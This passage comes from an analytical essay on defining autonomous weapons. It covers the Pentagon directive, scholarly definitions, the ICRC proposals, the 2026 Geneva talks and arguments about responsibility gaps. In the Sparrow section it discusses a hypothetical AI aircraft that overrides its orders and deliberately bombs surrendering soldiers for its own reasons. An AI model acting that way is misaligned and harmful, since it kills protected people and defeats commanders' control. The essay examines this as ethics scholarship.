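The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate without manual control. This requirement and those for rigorous testing also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Classifying a weapon as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous mainly affects whether very senior officials have to sign off on it.

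The effect of those signatures is hard to judge. In 2022, ten years after the directive came out, CSIS reported that no part of the department had tried to obtain them. CSIS takes this as strong evidence that the review is demanding, but the exemptions may instead have covered most of what the services wanted to build. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

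### Similar seekers, different classes

In his 2014 article, Scharre uses several existing weapons to show what "select" means in practice. The first is an air-to-air missile that locks on to its target only after launch. The pilot may see the enemy aircraft only as data on a screen. If he decides it is right to attack, he fires the missile, which flies to a point in the sky, turns on its seeker and searches for anything that fits its parameters. He cannot call it back. Scharre still classes the missile as semi-autonomous, because the pilot chose those aircraft and fired so that nothing else should be within the seeker's view.

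The American sensor fuzed weapon is used against groups of vehicles. It releases small "skeets" with infrared sensors, each of which fires a charge when it detects a hot object below. The pilot chooses the group of tanks but not which skeet will hit which tank, so this weapon is semi-autonomous too. Scharre adds that if a pilot launched it into an area without knowing of any particular vehicles there, the same hardware would be selecting its own targets.

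The Harpy is an Israeli drone that can circle over a region for up to nine hours. It compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars and dives into the source when it finds a match. Scharre counts it as autonomous because the person who launches it believes there are enemy radars in the area but does not know which of them it will hit. He points out that its seeker may work the same way as that of an ordinary missile fired at a radar somebody has already chosen. The Harpy flies longer and probably searches a wider area, but he thinks the key difference is the intended use and "the decision in the mind of the human operator".

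An encapsulated torpedo mine waits under water until a ship passes, then opens a capsule and releases a torpedo that tracks a nearby vessel. In Scharre's view, it selects its own target because it can send a torpedo after a ship, while an ordinary mine explodes where it was laid. The directive excludes mines but does not specify whether the exclusion covers mines that launch torpedoes.

The defensive systems Aegis, used on US Navy ships, and Patriot, used on land, have a mode in which a person decides each time whether to fire. They also have a wartime mode in which they engage every incoming threat that meets set parameters while a person supervises. Scharre warns that the supervisor may not realise the system is malfunctioning until it has fired at the wrong target. The Pentagon's definition covers the wartime mode, even though a person can still shut the system down.

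The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that the Pentagon's categories are imprecise, because a single system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells can belong to several of them, depending on its mode. This is not necessarily a fault, since it is reasonable for the classification to change if a switch changes who decides when to fire. But it means that the classification describes an arrangement between people and a machine, so examining the machine alone is not enough to determine it.

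Suppose two crews attack enemy radars with weapons whose seekers work the same way. One crew has chosen a radar on a hilltop and knows that nobody lives nearby. The other crew has sent its weapon to search a district that the crew believes contains several radars, without knowing whether any of them is next to a school. The second crew has more reason to be careful because it doesn't know whether civilians are near the target. If it had surveyed the whole district and found no civilians, most of that reason would disappear, even though the weapon would still select the target.

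The selection criterion is thus a fairly good proxy for how much users know about their target, since people who pick a particular target have usually looked at it. But a pilot who picks a blip based on poor information may know less about his target than someone who sends a Harpy over a desert where only the enemy operates.

Knowledge already matters directly in the law of armed conflict. Under the rule of proportionality, as the Lieber Institute article explains, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attackers expected was excessive compared with the military advantage they expected. The test is based on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on how the attack turned out. The same rule can govern both crews, but the second may find it harder to satisfy, because people who cannot say where their weapon will strike have little basis for estimating whom it will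 hurt.

### Roff's dilemma

Scharre's classification relies on one understanding of "select". Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, argued that the word is much less clear than it looks. In a published debate, her fellow contributors proposed regulating autonomous weapons instead of banning them, and she complained that they had never defined what they would regulate. She thought the Pentagon's definition had two possible readings, both unsatisfactory.

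On the first reading, Roff (2016), in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, takes "select" to mean scanning an area for a particular input, such as a radar signature or the image of a face. But a weapon that does this is hunting for a target that a human has already selected, by programming its parameters or by specifying an object or an area. Roff concludes that such a weapon is only automatic. (She applies that word even to sophisticated weapons that follow preset rules, which others would call automated.)

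On the second reading, selecting a target means only sensing it. Cruise missiles, torpedoes, sea mines and defences against rockets and mortars all sense targets and fire on them, so they would count as autonomous. Roff thinks it highly unlikely that any state would accept this. If she is right about both readings, the definition covers either almost no weapons or far too many.

Roff herself would draw the line at learning. Sophisticated automatic weapons may move and navigate by themselves, but they cannot learn or change their goals. "Limited learning" weapons can learn and change their sub-goals while deployed. Roff thinks only these truly select a target from a range of objects or persons, because they pursue a military objective as soldiers do when they work out how best to take a hill. She would ban them and regulate the automatic weapons, which she thinks could still cause havoc among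 civilians.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because choosing a description is different from choosing a thing that fits it. A police chief who orders officers to stop anyone in a red coat has not chosen to stop Mrs Jones, even if she is wearing one. The Harpy's programmers chose types of radar, but nobody chose the particular radar it eventually hits. The 2023 directive relies on this difference when it says that a model of tank is not a specific target group. "Select" therefore has a third meaning, to settle on a particular target from among those that fit the description.

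The Lieber Institute article claims, much as Roff does, that the engineers who programmed a defensive system truly make the targeting decision. In one sense they do, and they should answer for a bad program. But an engineer who wrote the code years ago cannot know what is beside the radar when the weapon is used, and someone has to be responsible for finding out.

The other half of the dilemma also has a gap. Roff is right that it would be strange to call a cruise missile autonomous if a person chose its target. But the United States does classify some defences against rockets as autonomous, and exempts them from senior review. According to CSIS, the Harpy's manufacturer openly acknowledges that the weapon is autonomous.

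The Harpy is decades old and works without machine learning, so Roff would have to class it as automatic, even though its crew does not know what it will hit. Her distinction would separate it from a second drone that refined its library of radar signatures during flight. But if both drones made equally few mistakes and their crews were equally well informed, it is hard to see why governments should ban one and merely regulate the other.

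The change of sub-goals is a better reason for concern. A Harpy's crew knows that it will attack a source of radar signals. A weapon assigned to stop a convoy by any method it could find might destroy a bridge, and its users might never have considered who was on the bridge. The concern is again that people cannot anticipate what the weapon will do, so Roff's argument is strongest when a weapon that meets the learning criterion also meets the unpredictability criterion.

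Her definition also leaves out learning that ends before deployment. Engineers can train a recognition system on thousands of images and then stop it from changing before launch. Its users may still find it hard to predict, but it does not learn "while deployed". The V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. If its software stays the same in flight, it is automatic under Roff's definition, like the Harpy.

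### A rough line for a limited purpose

A defender of the directive could reply that Roff expects too much of its definition. The policy only identifies weapons that need an extra level of scrutiny and, as Kahn emphasises, neither prohibits nor permits any specific type. It can do this without a perfect definition, just as a hospital can offer everyone over sixty an additional heart scan without a theory of old age. If the Pentagon's definition is slightly wrong, some weapons will go through a review they did not need. Others will miss a review that would have been useful, but these must still meet the directive's testing requirements. The 2023 revision also set up a working group that can advise on doubtful cases.

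This is a good reply as far as the directive is concerned. But a rough line works only if the people applying it know roughly where it is, and Pelini's mistake shows that some did not. It also works only while the penalty for being on the wrong side is small. Anyone who uses the same words to define a ban needs a more exact line.

### Anthropic's refusal

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It later reportedly asked the companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic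 went to court, and a district court granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay, which the Congressional Research Service describes as undoing the injunction.

The Pentagon's directive has no category called "fully autonomous". The Congressional Research Service treats the phrase as meaning what the directive defines as an autonomous weapon, but that definition also covers supervised systems, which many people would not call fully autonomous. The Pentagon and Anthropic could therefore have agreed on the phrase and still disagreed about whether Anthropic's limit applied to a weapon supervised by an operator.

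Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. His objection concerns current frontier AI, so it does not count against a Patriot battery running well-tested conventional code. It may count against an AI system that only recommends targets, if the system is often wrong and the operator has ten seconds to approve each recommendation. Requiring a person to select the target reduces the danger only if that person has the time and information to notice mistakes.

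Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example that would be hard to classify. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that its reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The article says the directive is unclear on whether the drones would still be attacking a group that a person selected if they searched the area for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation. It says it is also unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the drones then broke the law.

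The Pentagon can manage the uncertainty because officials can review the swarm if they are in doubt. For a company that has promised never to supply fully autonomous weapons, the classification determines whether it has broken its promise. The commander's responsibility is easier to think about without the label, by asking whether he knew that tanks usually scatter, whether he knew what else was in the area and whether he could have called the drones off.

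Just Security concludes that autonomy depends on the choice to let a system act alone, as well as on its technical ability to do so. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A supplier that wants to prevent autonomous use would therefore have to control how its customer uses the product, which the Pentagon did not want Anthropic to do.

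Other people object to autonomous weapons because they believe a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. The Pentagon's definition also fits this objection poorly, since it puts a gun that shoots down rockets in the same class as a drone that hunts soldiers. The exemptions fit the objection better because they distinguish between equipment and people.

### The revision of 2026

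On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and says that commanders remain accountable for its use, but it does not define an autonomous weapon. Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that significantly weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

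The deadline passed in early September. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 definition seems to remain in force. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department has meanwhile been setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and that an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it.

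Some senators want to put the policy into law. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), uses the Pentagon's definition almost word for word. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included substantial parts of Kelly's bill in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would make the senior review law and require weapons to be designed and used so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The draft would also ban the use of AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

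The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, while Democrats blocked the Senate's. The text the House committee approved was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Congress does not appear to have enacted a final version by early December.

Supporters of the Senate measure worry about harm without a clear human decision-maker. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), says the United States could be legally and ethically exposed if autonomous systems killed civilians without such a decision-maker. A weapon like the Harpy does have one, though, because somebody decided to launch it over a particular area, much as Edward Briney decided to wire a shotgun to a door. But that person may have known too little to decide well. Records of target selection would help investigators afterwards, but they would not give the crew more information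 before launch.

A duty to let operators intervene could do more. If Congress applied it only to autonomous weapons, a Harpy drone that nobody could stop would violate it, while an air-to-air missile with the same limitation would be exempt. There is good reason to treat them differently, because a missile reaches its target quickly, whereas conditions on the ground, including who is standing next to the radar, can change while a drone circles for nine hours. Limits on how long and how far a weapon may search would address this danger directly, and since 2023 the Pentagon's directive has required limits of time and area for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

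## Stricter definitions of autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

The Pentagon's definition counts even the decades-old Harpy as autonomous. Some governments and scholars prefer stricter definitions, which count only machines that understand their orders or can learn. These are closer to what most people imagine killer robots to be, but they risk leaving out most of the weapons armies now use.

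### The British definition

In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence published a doctrine on unmanned aircraft that defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would use this understanding and what it perceived around it to choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. The year before, British officials had given diplomats in Geneva an even stricter definition, under which a fully autonomous weapon would have to understand what a commander wanted to do "and perhaps more importantly why".

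Suppose a commander orders a pilot to destroy a bridge so that enemy tanks cannot reach a town. The pilot finds that a flood has swept the bridge away, but the river has since dropped and the tanks are crossing at a ford. A pilot who understands the reason for the order will at least report the ford. A weapon would need a similar ability to meet the British standard, and the Harpy lacks it.

The same doctrine stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". This was true under the ministry's own definition, and would have stayed true even if Britain had bought Harpies. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think the definition was apparently designed to let the government reject autonomous weapons in public. The campaign group Article 36 complained in 2018 that such statements "could appear progressive without actually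 applying any constraint". A House of Lords committee found Britain out of step with its allies, which define autonomous weapons by whether a person intervenes rather than by what the machine understands.

France and China, like Britain, have defined autonomous weapons strictly. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions, including theirs. France stated in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons "do not currently exist". China's 2018 definition lists five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it kills regardless of conditions and targets. A weapon like that would already break the law of armed conflict, which forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a state that promised never to build one would give up nothing it was allowed to have.

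The British standard is of some use in deciding who deserves blame, since a machine that grasped why its commander wanted something would have part of the understanding that an intervening agent needs. But the ministry was describing its arsenal, and for that purpose the standard is backwards, because a weapon that understands nothing about its orders needs at least as much supervision as one that understands them.

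In 2022 the ministry replaced the document with a broader doctrine on air power. Lundgren and Wood report that the new definition is less strict than the old one but still narrower than the American one. Britain also changed its assurance, and now says that it has no "armed autonomous aircraft systems" and does not intend to develop them. It had also adopted NATO's definition, under which an autonomous system pursues goals within set parameters through a "potentially unpredictable" course of action. Taddeo and Blanchard complained that Britain had done so without withdrawing its earlier definitions, which set different requirements.

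### Changing states and changing rules

Taddeo and Blanchard wanted a definition that would favour neither side of the debate. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment without another agent's direct intervention. It "may also" be able to change its own transition rules. Someone must deploy it to exert physical force on an object or a person, and it must be able to identify, select or attack the target without another agent's intervention.

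In computer science, an "artificial agent" is something that takes in information and acts towards a goal. Taddeo and Blanchard use the term to exclude landmines, which have no goal and merely react to a trigger. Lundgren and Wood object that agency implies being able to take responsibility, so no existing machine could qualify. This is unfair to Taddeo and Blanchard, who are plainly using the word in its technical sense, not its moral one.

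A machine's internal state is how it is configured at a given moment, and a transition rule determines which state comes next. At 8.40, the lift with the fixed timer has its doors open, and its timer has counted two seconds. A second later it changes state by starting to close the doors, although nobody has pressed anything. Its rule, which is to close the doors after three seconds between eight and nine o'clock, stays the same until an engineer rewrites it. The learning lift can change its own rule, replacing "five seconds" with "three seconds" after a month of traffic data.

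If the fixed lift were a weapon, it would therefore seem to pass the minimum test for autonomy. Taddeo and Blanchard accept this kind of result, since they write that rule-based and learning systems both qualify. But a machine that follows rules set in advance is usually called automated, so they keep the distinction between automated and autonomous machines sharp by classing many automated machines as autonomous.

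The phrase "without the direct intervention of another agent" is close to the no-input criterion. The word "direct" matters because the engineer who wrote the lift's rule did intervene, but earlier. Taddeo and Blanchard also separate intervention from control, so a weapon that acts by itself is still autonomous when a sergeant is watching, ready to switch it off. They think the important decisions are about how much control people should keep, however autonomous the machine becomes.

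Beyond the no-input criterion, the definition requires a goal and an internal state that the machine can change by itself. These additions may not exclude much. A landmine with a clock that disarms it after thirty days, for example, would change its own state without anybody touching it. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that the mine still has no goal, whereas a gun that shoots down rockets corrects its aim as new information comes in. That difference is real, but it mostly concerns how well the weapon hits its targets. It doesn't determine who should answer for the hit or how closely anyone should have been watching.

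The definition is also broader than it looks in one respect, because a weapon need only be able to identify, select *or* attack a target alone. Read literally, this includes a missile that steers itself to an aircraft the pilot has chosen, a type of weapon the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard may have meant "and", because they later discuss a weapon whose "selecting and attacking functions" are autonomous.

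Lundgren and Wood have a better objection to the clause about deployment, which is that it makes a machine's classification depend on how the machine is used. An armed drone would stop being an autonomous weapon on days when its owners sent it out only to take photographs, and a self-driving car would become one if an insurgent used it to ram the gates of a base. An official who has to review a weapon before the army buys it needs a classification that does not change with every mission.

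### Would the definition make the weapons unlawful?

Lundgren and Wood's main complaint is about learning. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 51 prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Engineers have to test a weapon to satisfy these rules. But a weapon that keeps learning in the field is no longer the one they tested, as a UN research institute pointed out in 2017.

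Lundgren and Wood conclude that such weapons almost certainly could not pass the necessary tests. If learning is part of the definition, the only reasonable response to autonomous weapons is to ban them all, so the definition settles the debate in advance.

Taddeo and Blanchard's best reply is that the words "may also" in their definition make the ability to change rules optional. They say that autonomous weapons can work without it, and give the example of a system that detects an incoming object and fires at it according to a program. Nothing about that weapon prevents engineers from testing it.

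Lundgren and Wood also claim that a weapon able to change its own internal states would be illegal to deploy. This is hard to accept, because a guided missile changes its internal states whenever it updates its estimate of the target's position, and countries have been testing and using guided missiles for decades.

Taddeo and Blanchard undermine their own best reply to this complaint later in the article. There they say it is important for the definition to include adaptability, and they describe the definition as referring to an agent "endowed with some abilities for changing its transition rules". This description omits the word "may", so it makes learning a requirement, and on that reading the complaint is correct. The wording of the definition itself should probably prevail, but nobody drafting a treaty would want to depend on that.

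Even if the definition required autonomous weapons to learn, that alone would not make them illegal, because their legality would also depend on what they could learn. If a gun learns only to correct for wear in its own barrel, within limits set by engineers, they can test it at both ends of the range. But they can't test a drone that learns to recognise new kinds of target on those it has not learned yet. Lundgren and Wood's argument is convincing for the drone but much less so for the gun.

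A definition can also be sound even if everything it covers is illegal. A chemist's definition of a nerve agent picks out substances that a treaty bans as weapons, and nobody calls the definition prejudiced. The problem with "autonomous weapon" is that the United States already uses the term for missile defences it considers lawful and useful. If some people use the term for those defences and others use it for weapons that nobody can test, they may think they disagree about a ban when they have different weapons in mind.

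### A base definition with modules

Lundgren and Wood propose starting with a broad definition and adding to it. Their base definition covers any machine-based weapon that, when switched on and working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes animals such as combat dogs and the bats to which American researchers hoped to attach firebombs in the Second World War. Defining a weapon by what it can do when working properly prevents a drone from escaping regulation because of a temporary fault.

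Anyone who needs a more specific definition then adds modules for how autonomous the weapon is, which functions it performs alone, whether its designers meant it to kill and whether it targets people or equipment. Other modules cover movement, swarming, explosive force, electronic warfare, cyberattacks and propaganda.

The module for functions uses a military list of the steps in an attack (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess). Lundgren and Wood are much less worried about a machine tracking a target that a person has identified than about a machine finding a target and passing it to a person to track. A rule based only on who fires would treat both cases the same.

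It is unclear whether this preserves the distinction between autonomous weapons and others or replaces it with a list of properties. The base definition is essentially the Pentagon's selection criterion with two corrections, and Lundgren and Wood say that by itself it is useful only for the most general rules. They also say that the Pentagon's wording covers even landmines. It is hard to think of a duty that suits everything from a landmine to a swarm of drones but not an ordinary guided missile. Armies should test all their weapons, for example, and know roughly where each will strike.

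The base definition covers both a ship-mounted gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts soldiers, but it excludes a similar drone that gives an exhausted operator five seconds to approve each attack. A sensible regulator would group the two drones together, because both hunt people and neither leaves anyone time to look properly. The modules for target and function could group them this way, but only if the regulator were willing to ignore the base definition.

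The proposal mostly replaces the line between automated and autonomous weapons with a list of properties. That may well be an improvement, since those properties are closer to the reasons people worry. A defender could add that officials still need a way to decide which weapons to check against the list, and that the base definition is good enough for this. Perhaps it is, but then the definition only selects weapons for review, and the legal consequences depend on which of the listed properties a weapon has.

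In their module for level of autonomy, Lundgren and Wood write "level n" and leave others to fill in the number. They suggest a sliding scale from mechanical devices to full moral agents. But the landmine falls at opposite ends of Scharre's separate dimensions, so it has no obvious place on a single scale. Whoever filled in the number would have to decide which dimension to measure, which would reopen the old dispute.

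### The Red Cross's two prohibitions

The ICRC uses a broad definition too, but it proposes banning only some of the weapons the definition covers. In 2016 it defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force against people. For the rest, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It also wanted armies to use them only where there were no civilians, and under the supervision of people who could step in and switch them off.

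The ICRC has continued to press for a treaty. In late August 2026 it issued a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain (ICRC, 2026). The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for such an agreement.

The prohibition on weapons with unpredictable effects is a version of the unpredictability criterion, and it applies whatever the source of the unpredictability. It might allow a weapon that learned only within well-tested limits but forbid one with a short, fixed program if its users had no idea what it would hit. Because the rule covers use as well as design, an army might lawfully send a drone over an empty desert but not over a town.

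The prohibition concerns a weapon's effects, and understanding those effects need not mean predicting every particular act, just as it did not for the horses in *Mirvahedy*. A commander who cannot say which of six radars a drone will strike may still understand its effects well enough if all six are lawful targets and nobody lives nearby. The hardest word to apply is "sufficiently", which somebody would have to turn into a testing standard.

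The prohibition on targeting people, by contrast, applies however accurate the weapon is. Suppose two guns guard the same military post and make equally few mistakes. A soldier decides when to fire one, while the other detects approaching soldiers and fires by itself. The Red Cross would prohibit only the second. Here the selection criterion makes a difference even when danger, use and knowledge are the same.

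The usual argument for treating the two guns differently is about dignity. As Taddeo and Blanchard explain it, when a machine decides to kill a person, the wrong lies in that process, however sophisticated the machine is. If that is right, a gun on a tripwire wrongs its victim in the same way as a gun that learns. The argument therefore supports a line based on whether a human decides, but not one based on whether the machine learns.

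The argument does not obviously succeed. A gunner who shells an enemy trench may kill twenty soldiers without having considered any of them individually, and the law of armed conflict permits this. The gunner did decide to kill whoever was in that trench at that moment, but a commander who sends a drone to attack any enemy soldier in a certain valley during the next ten minutes has decided something quite similar. Anyone who thinks that only the soldiers in the valley suffer an indignity has to explain how the gunner treated the soldiers in the trench differently.

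There is also a practical argument for the prohibition. Lundgren and Wood note that machines are generally more reliable at identifying vehicles than at judging whether a person is a combatant. A soldier who is surrendering can look much like one who is not. This is a good reason for a ban at present, but it would weaken if machines improved, whereas the argument from dignity would not.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

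Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members meet in Geneva. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report listing elements for a possible agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the passage that describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results without an operator intervening.

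The passage does not require the machine to understand or learn anything. It is much closer to the Pentagon's definition than to Britain's old one, even though the group works by consensus and Britain is a member of the convention.

Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair read out how members had agreed to interpret the passage. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the passage concerns what a system is capable of doing, and the group had rejected proposals based on its purpose or main function. The chair also said that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. The Pentagon's 2023 revision makes the same distinction.

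A test based on what a weapon can do suits inspectors, who can examine a drone's software more easily than how its owner uses it. It is less suitable for deciding how an army may use the drone, because a weapon that can attack on its own would count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if its operators always made the final decision. Lundgren and Wood add that many systems meant only to destroy equipment can also kill people, for instance when debris from an intercepted missile falls on houses.

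Sari sees another problem in the word "combination". The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination", which Sari thinks limited the definition to parts that a weapon needs in order to work. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The new wording is looser. In a network of sensors and weapons, the sensor that finds a target may change from one attack to the next, and every sensor could contribute. States might then have to legally review equipment that nobody would normally call a weapon.

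The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old and only avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Delegations can agree on such wording more easily when it has few consequences. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations and that its description of autonomous weapons would not bind future talks. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

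### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members met from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had argued that the text understated progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Many governments wanted to start negotiating. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, puts the convention's membership at 128.

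Because the conference decides by consensus, a majority was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. It began as a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, it had become a plan to negotiate an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with the instrument's legal status left open. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the conference had dropped these words and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

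Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, but less partisan accounts describe the same outcome. The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding.

For now, the members have a description of lethal autonomous weapons but have attached no new prohibition to it. If they add one, governments that accepted the broad wording in September will have a reason to reopen it. A country that relies on automatic missile defences can tolerate a description that covers them, but it would be much less willing to accept the same wording in a ban.

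## Learning machines and the claim that no one is responsible

The description of autonomous weapons that experts adopted in Geneva does not require a weapon to learn. Many philosophers give learning much more weight because of an argument that goes back to Andreas Matthias. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argued that when a machine learns during use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fairly be held responsible for what it does. If he was right, our ordinary judgments about blame, and perhaps about liability, stop working once a machine learns during use.

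### The argument from control

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down his house is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody lights a candle expecting an explosion.

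Learning machines upset this arrangement, according to Matthias. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. She has enough control only if she knows the relevant facts, including how the machine will behave, and can choose what to do in the light of them.
3. When a machine changes its own rules during use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict its particular acts.
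4. So neither of them is responsible for those acts.

He discusses moral and legal responsibility together for most of the article, so he means his conclusion to cover damages as well as blame. He also thinks we cannot realistically give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do what we now want done.

In one of his examples, a lift that learns leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which causes a great loss. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic. Even with a mathematical proof that the lift would eventually minimise waiting times, no one could have predicted this particular wait.

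Another example is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. Matthias imagines an advanced version that experiments with its own walk and discovers that galloping saves its battery. It starts to gallop, though nobody programmed it to, and runs into a small child.

### From written rules to learned weights

Somebody wrote every instruction in a conventional program and can look for the faulty one afterwards. An expert system, an older kind of artificial intelligence, contains a list of rules, such as "if the engine will not turn and the headlights are dim, charge the battery". Its programmer may not know in what order it will apply the rules, but she can read and correct them.

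A neural network has no such list. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and uses the results to calculate an output. A single unit might decide, for example, whether a lift should close its doors early. One input is 1 between eight and nine o'clock and 0 at other times, and the other is the number of people waiting on other floors. The weights are 0.6 and 0.1, and the doors close early if the total exceeds 1. At 8.40, with five people waiting, the total is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the doors close early. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. If it lowers the second weight to 0.05, the total in the same situation is 0.85, and the doors stay open.

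An engineer can easily follow what two weights do, but in a network with millions of them, she will not find a line about rush hours to correct. Matthias says she can discover what the network has learned only by giving it test inputs and observing the results.

With reinforcement learning, the machine also keeps adjusting its weights by trial and error while in use. Matthias describes a ninety-floor tower with sixteen lifts and a week-long conference on one floor. The lifts should learn to wait at that floor, then unlearn the habit when the conference ends. Their designer has to accept that they will make mistakes while learning, because they can't improve without trying new things.

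### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for its own reasons, perhaps because prisoners are expensive to guard or because it wants revenge for robots the enemy has destroyed, and not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for a threat. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge when the aircraft does it.

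The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. If the aircraft also learns from experience, its choices may depend more on that experience than on its original program. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

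The commander seems a better candidate, since officers are responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts that the same would be true of the aircraft if its autonomy only meant that it was unpredictable. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because its orders influence its actions but don't determine them, so at some point blaming the commander would mean blaming her for decisions she did not control.

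The last candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. To punish it, we would have to make it suffer, and we would have to feel that we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever be capable of suffering in this way. If one were, we would have as much reason to keep it out of danger as we have to protect a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

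Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but not mature enough to deserve punishment. He believes that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. He does not extend this conclusion to the weapons that existed in 2007, which he considers similar to other long-range weapons that can go astray.

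Matthias's argument requires only a machine that learns and so becomes unpredictable, whereas Sparrow's requires one that makes its own choices in some stronger sense. Sparrow admits that the precise nature of this stronger sense "must remain somewhat mysterious".

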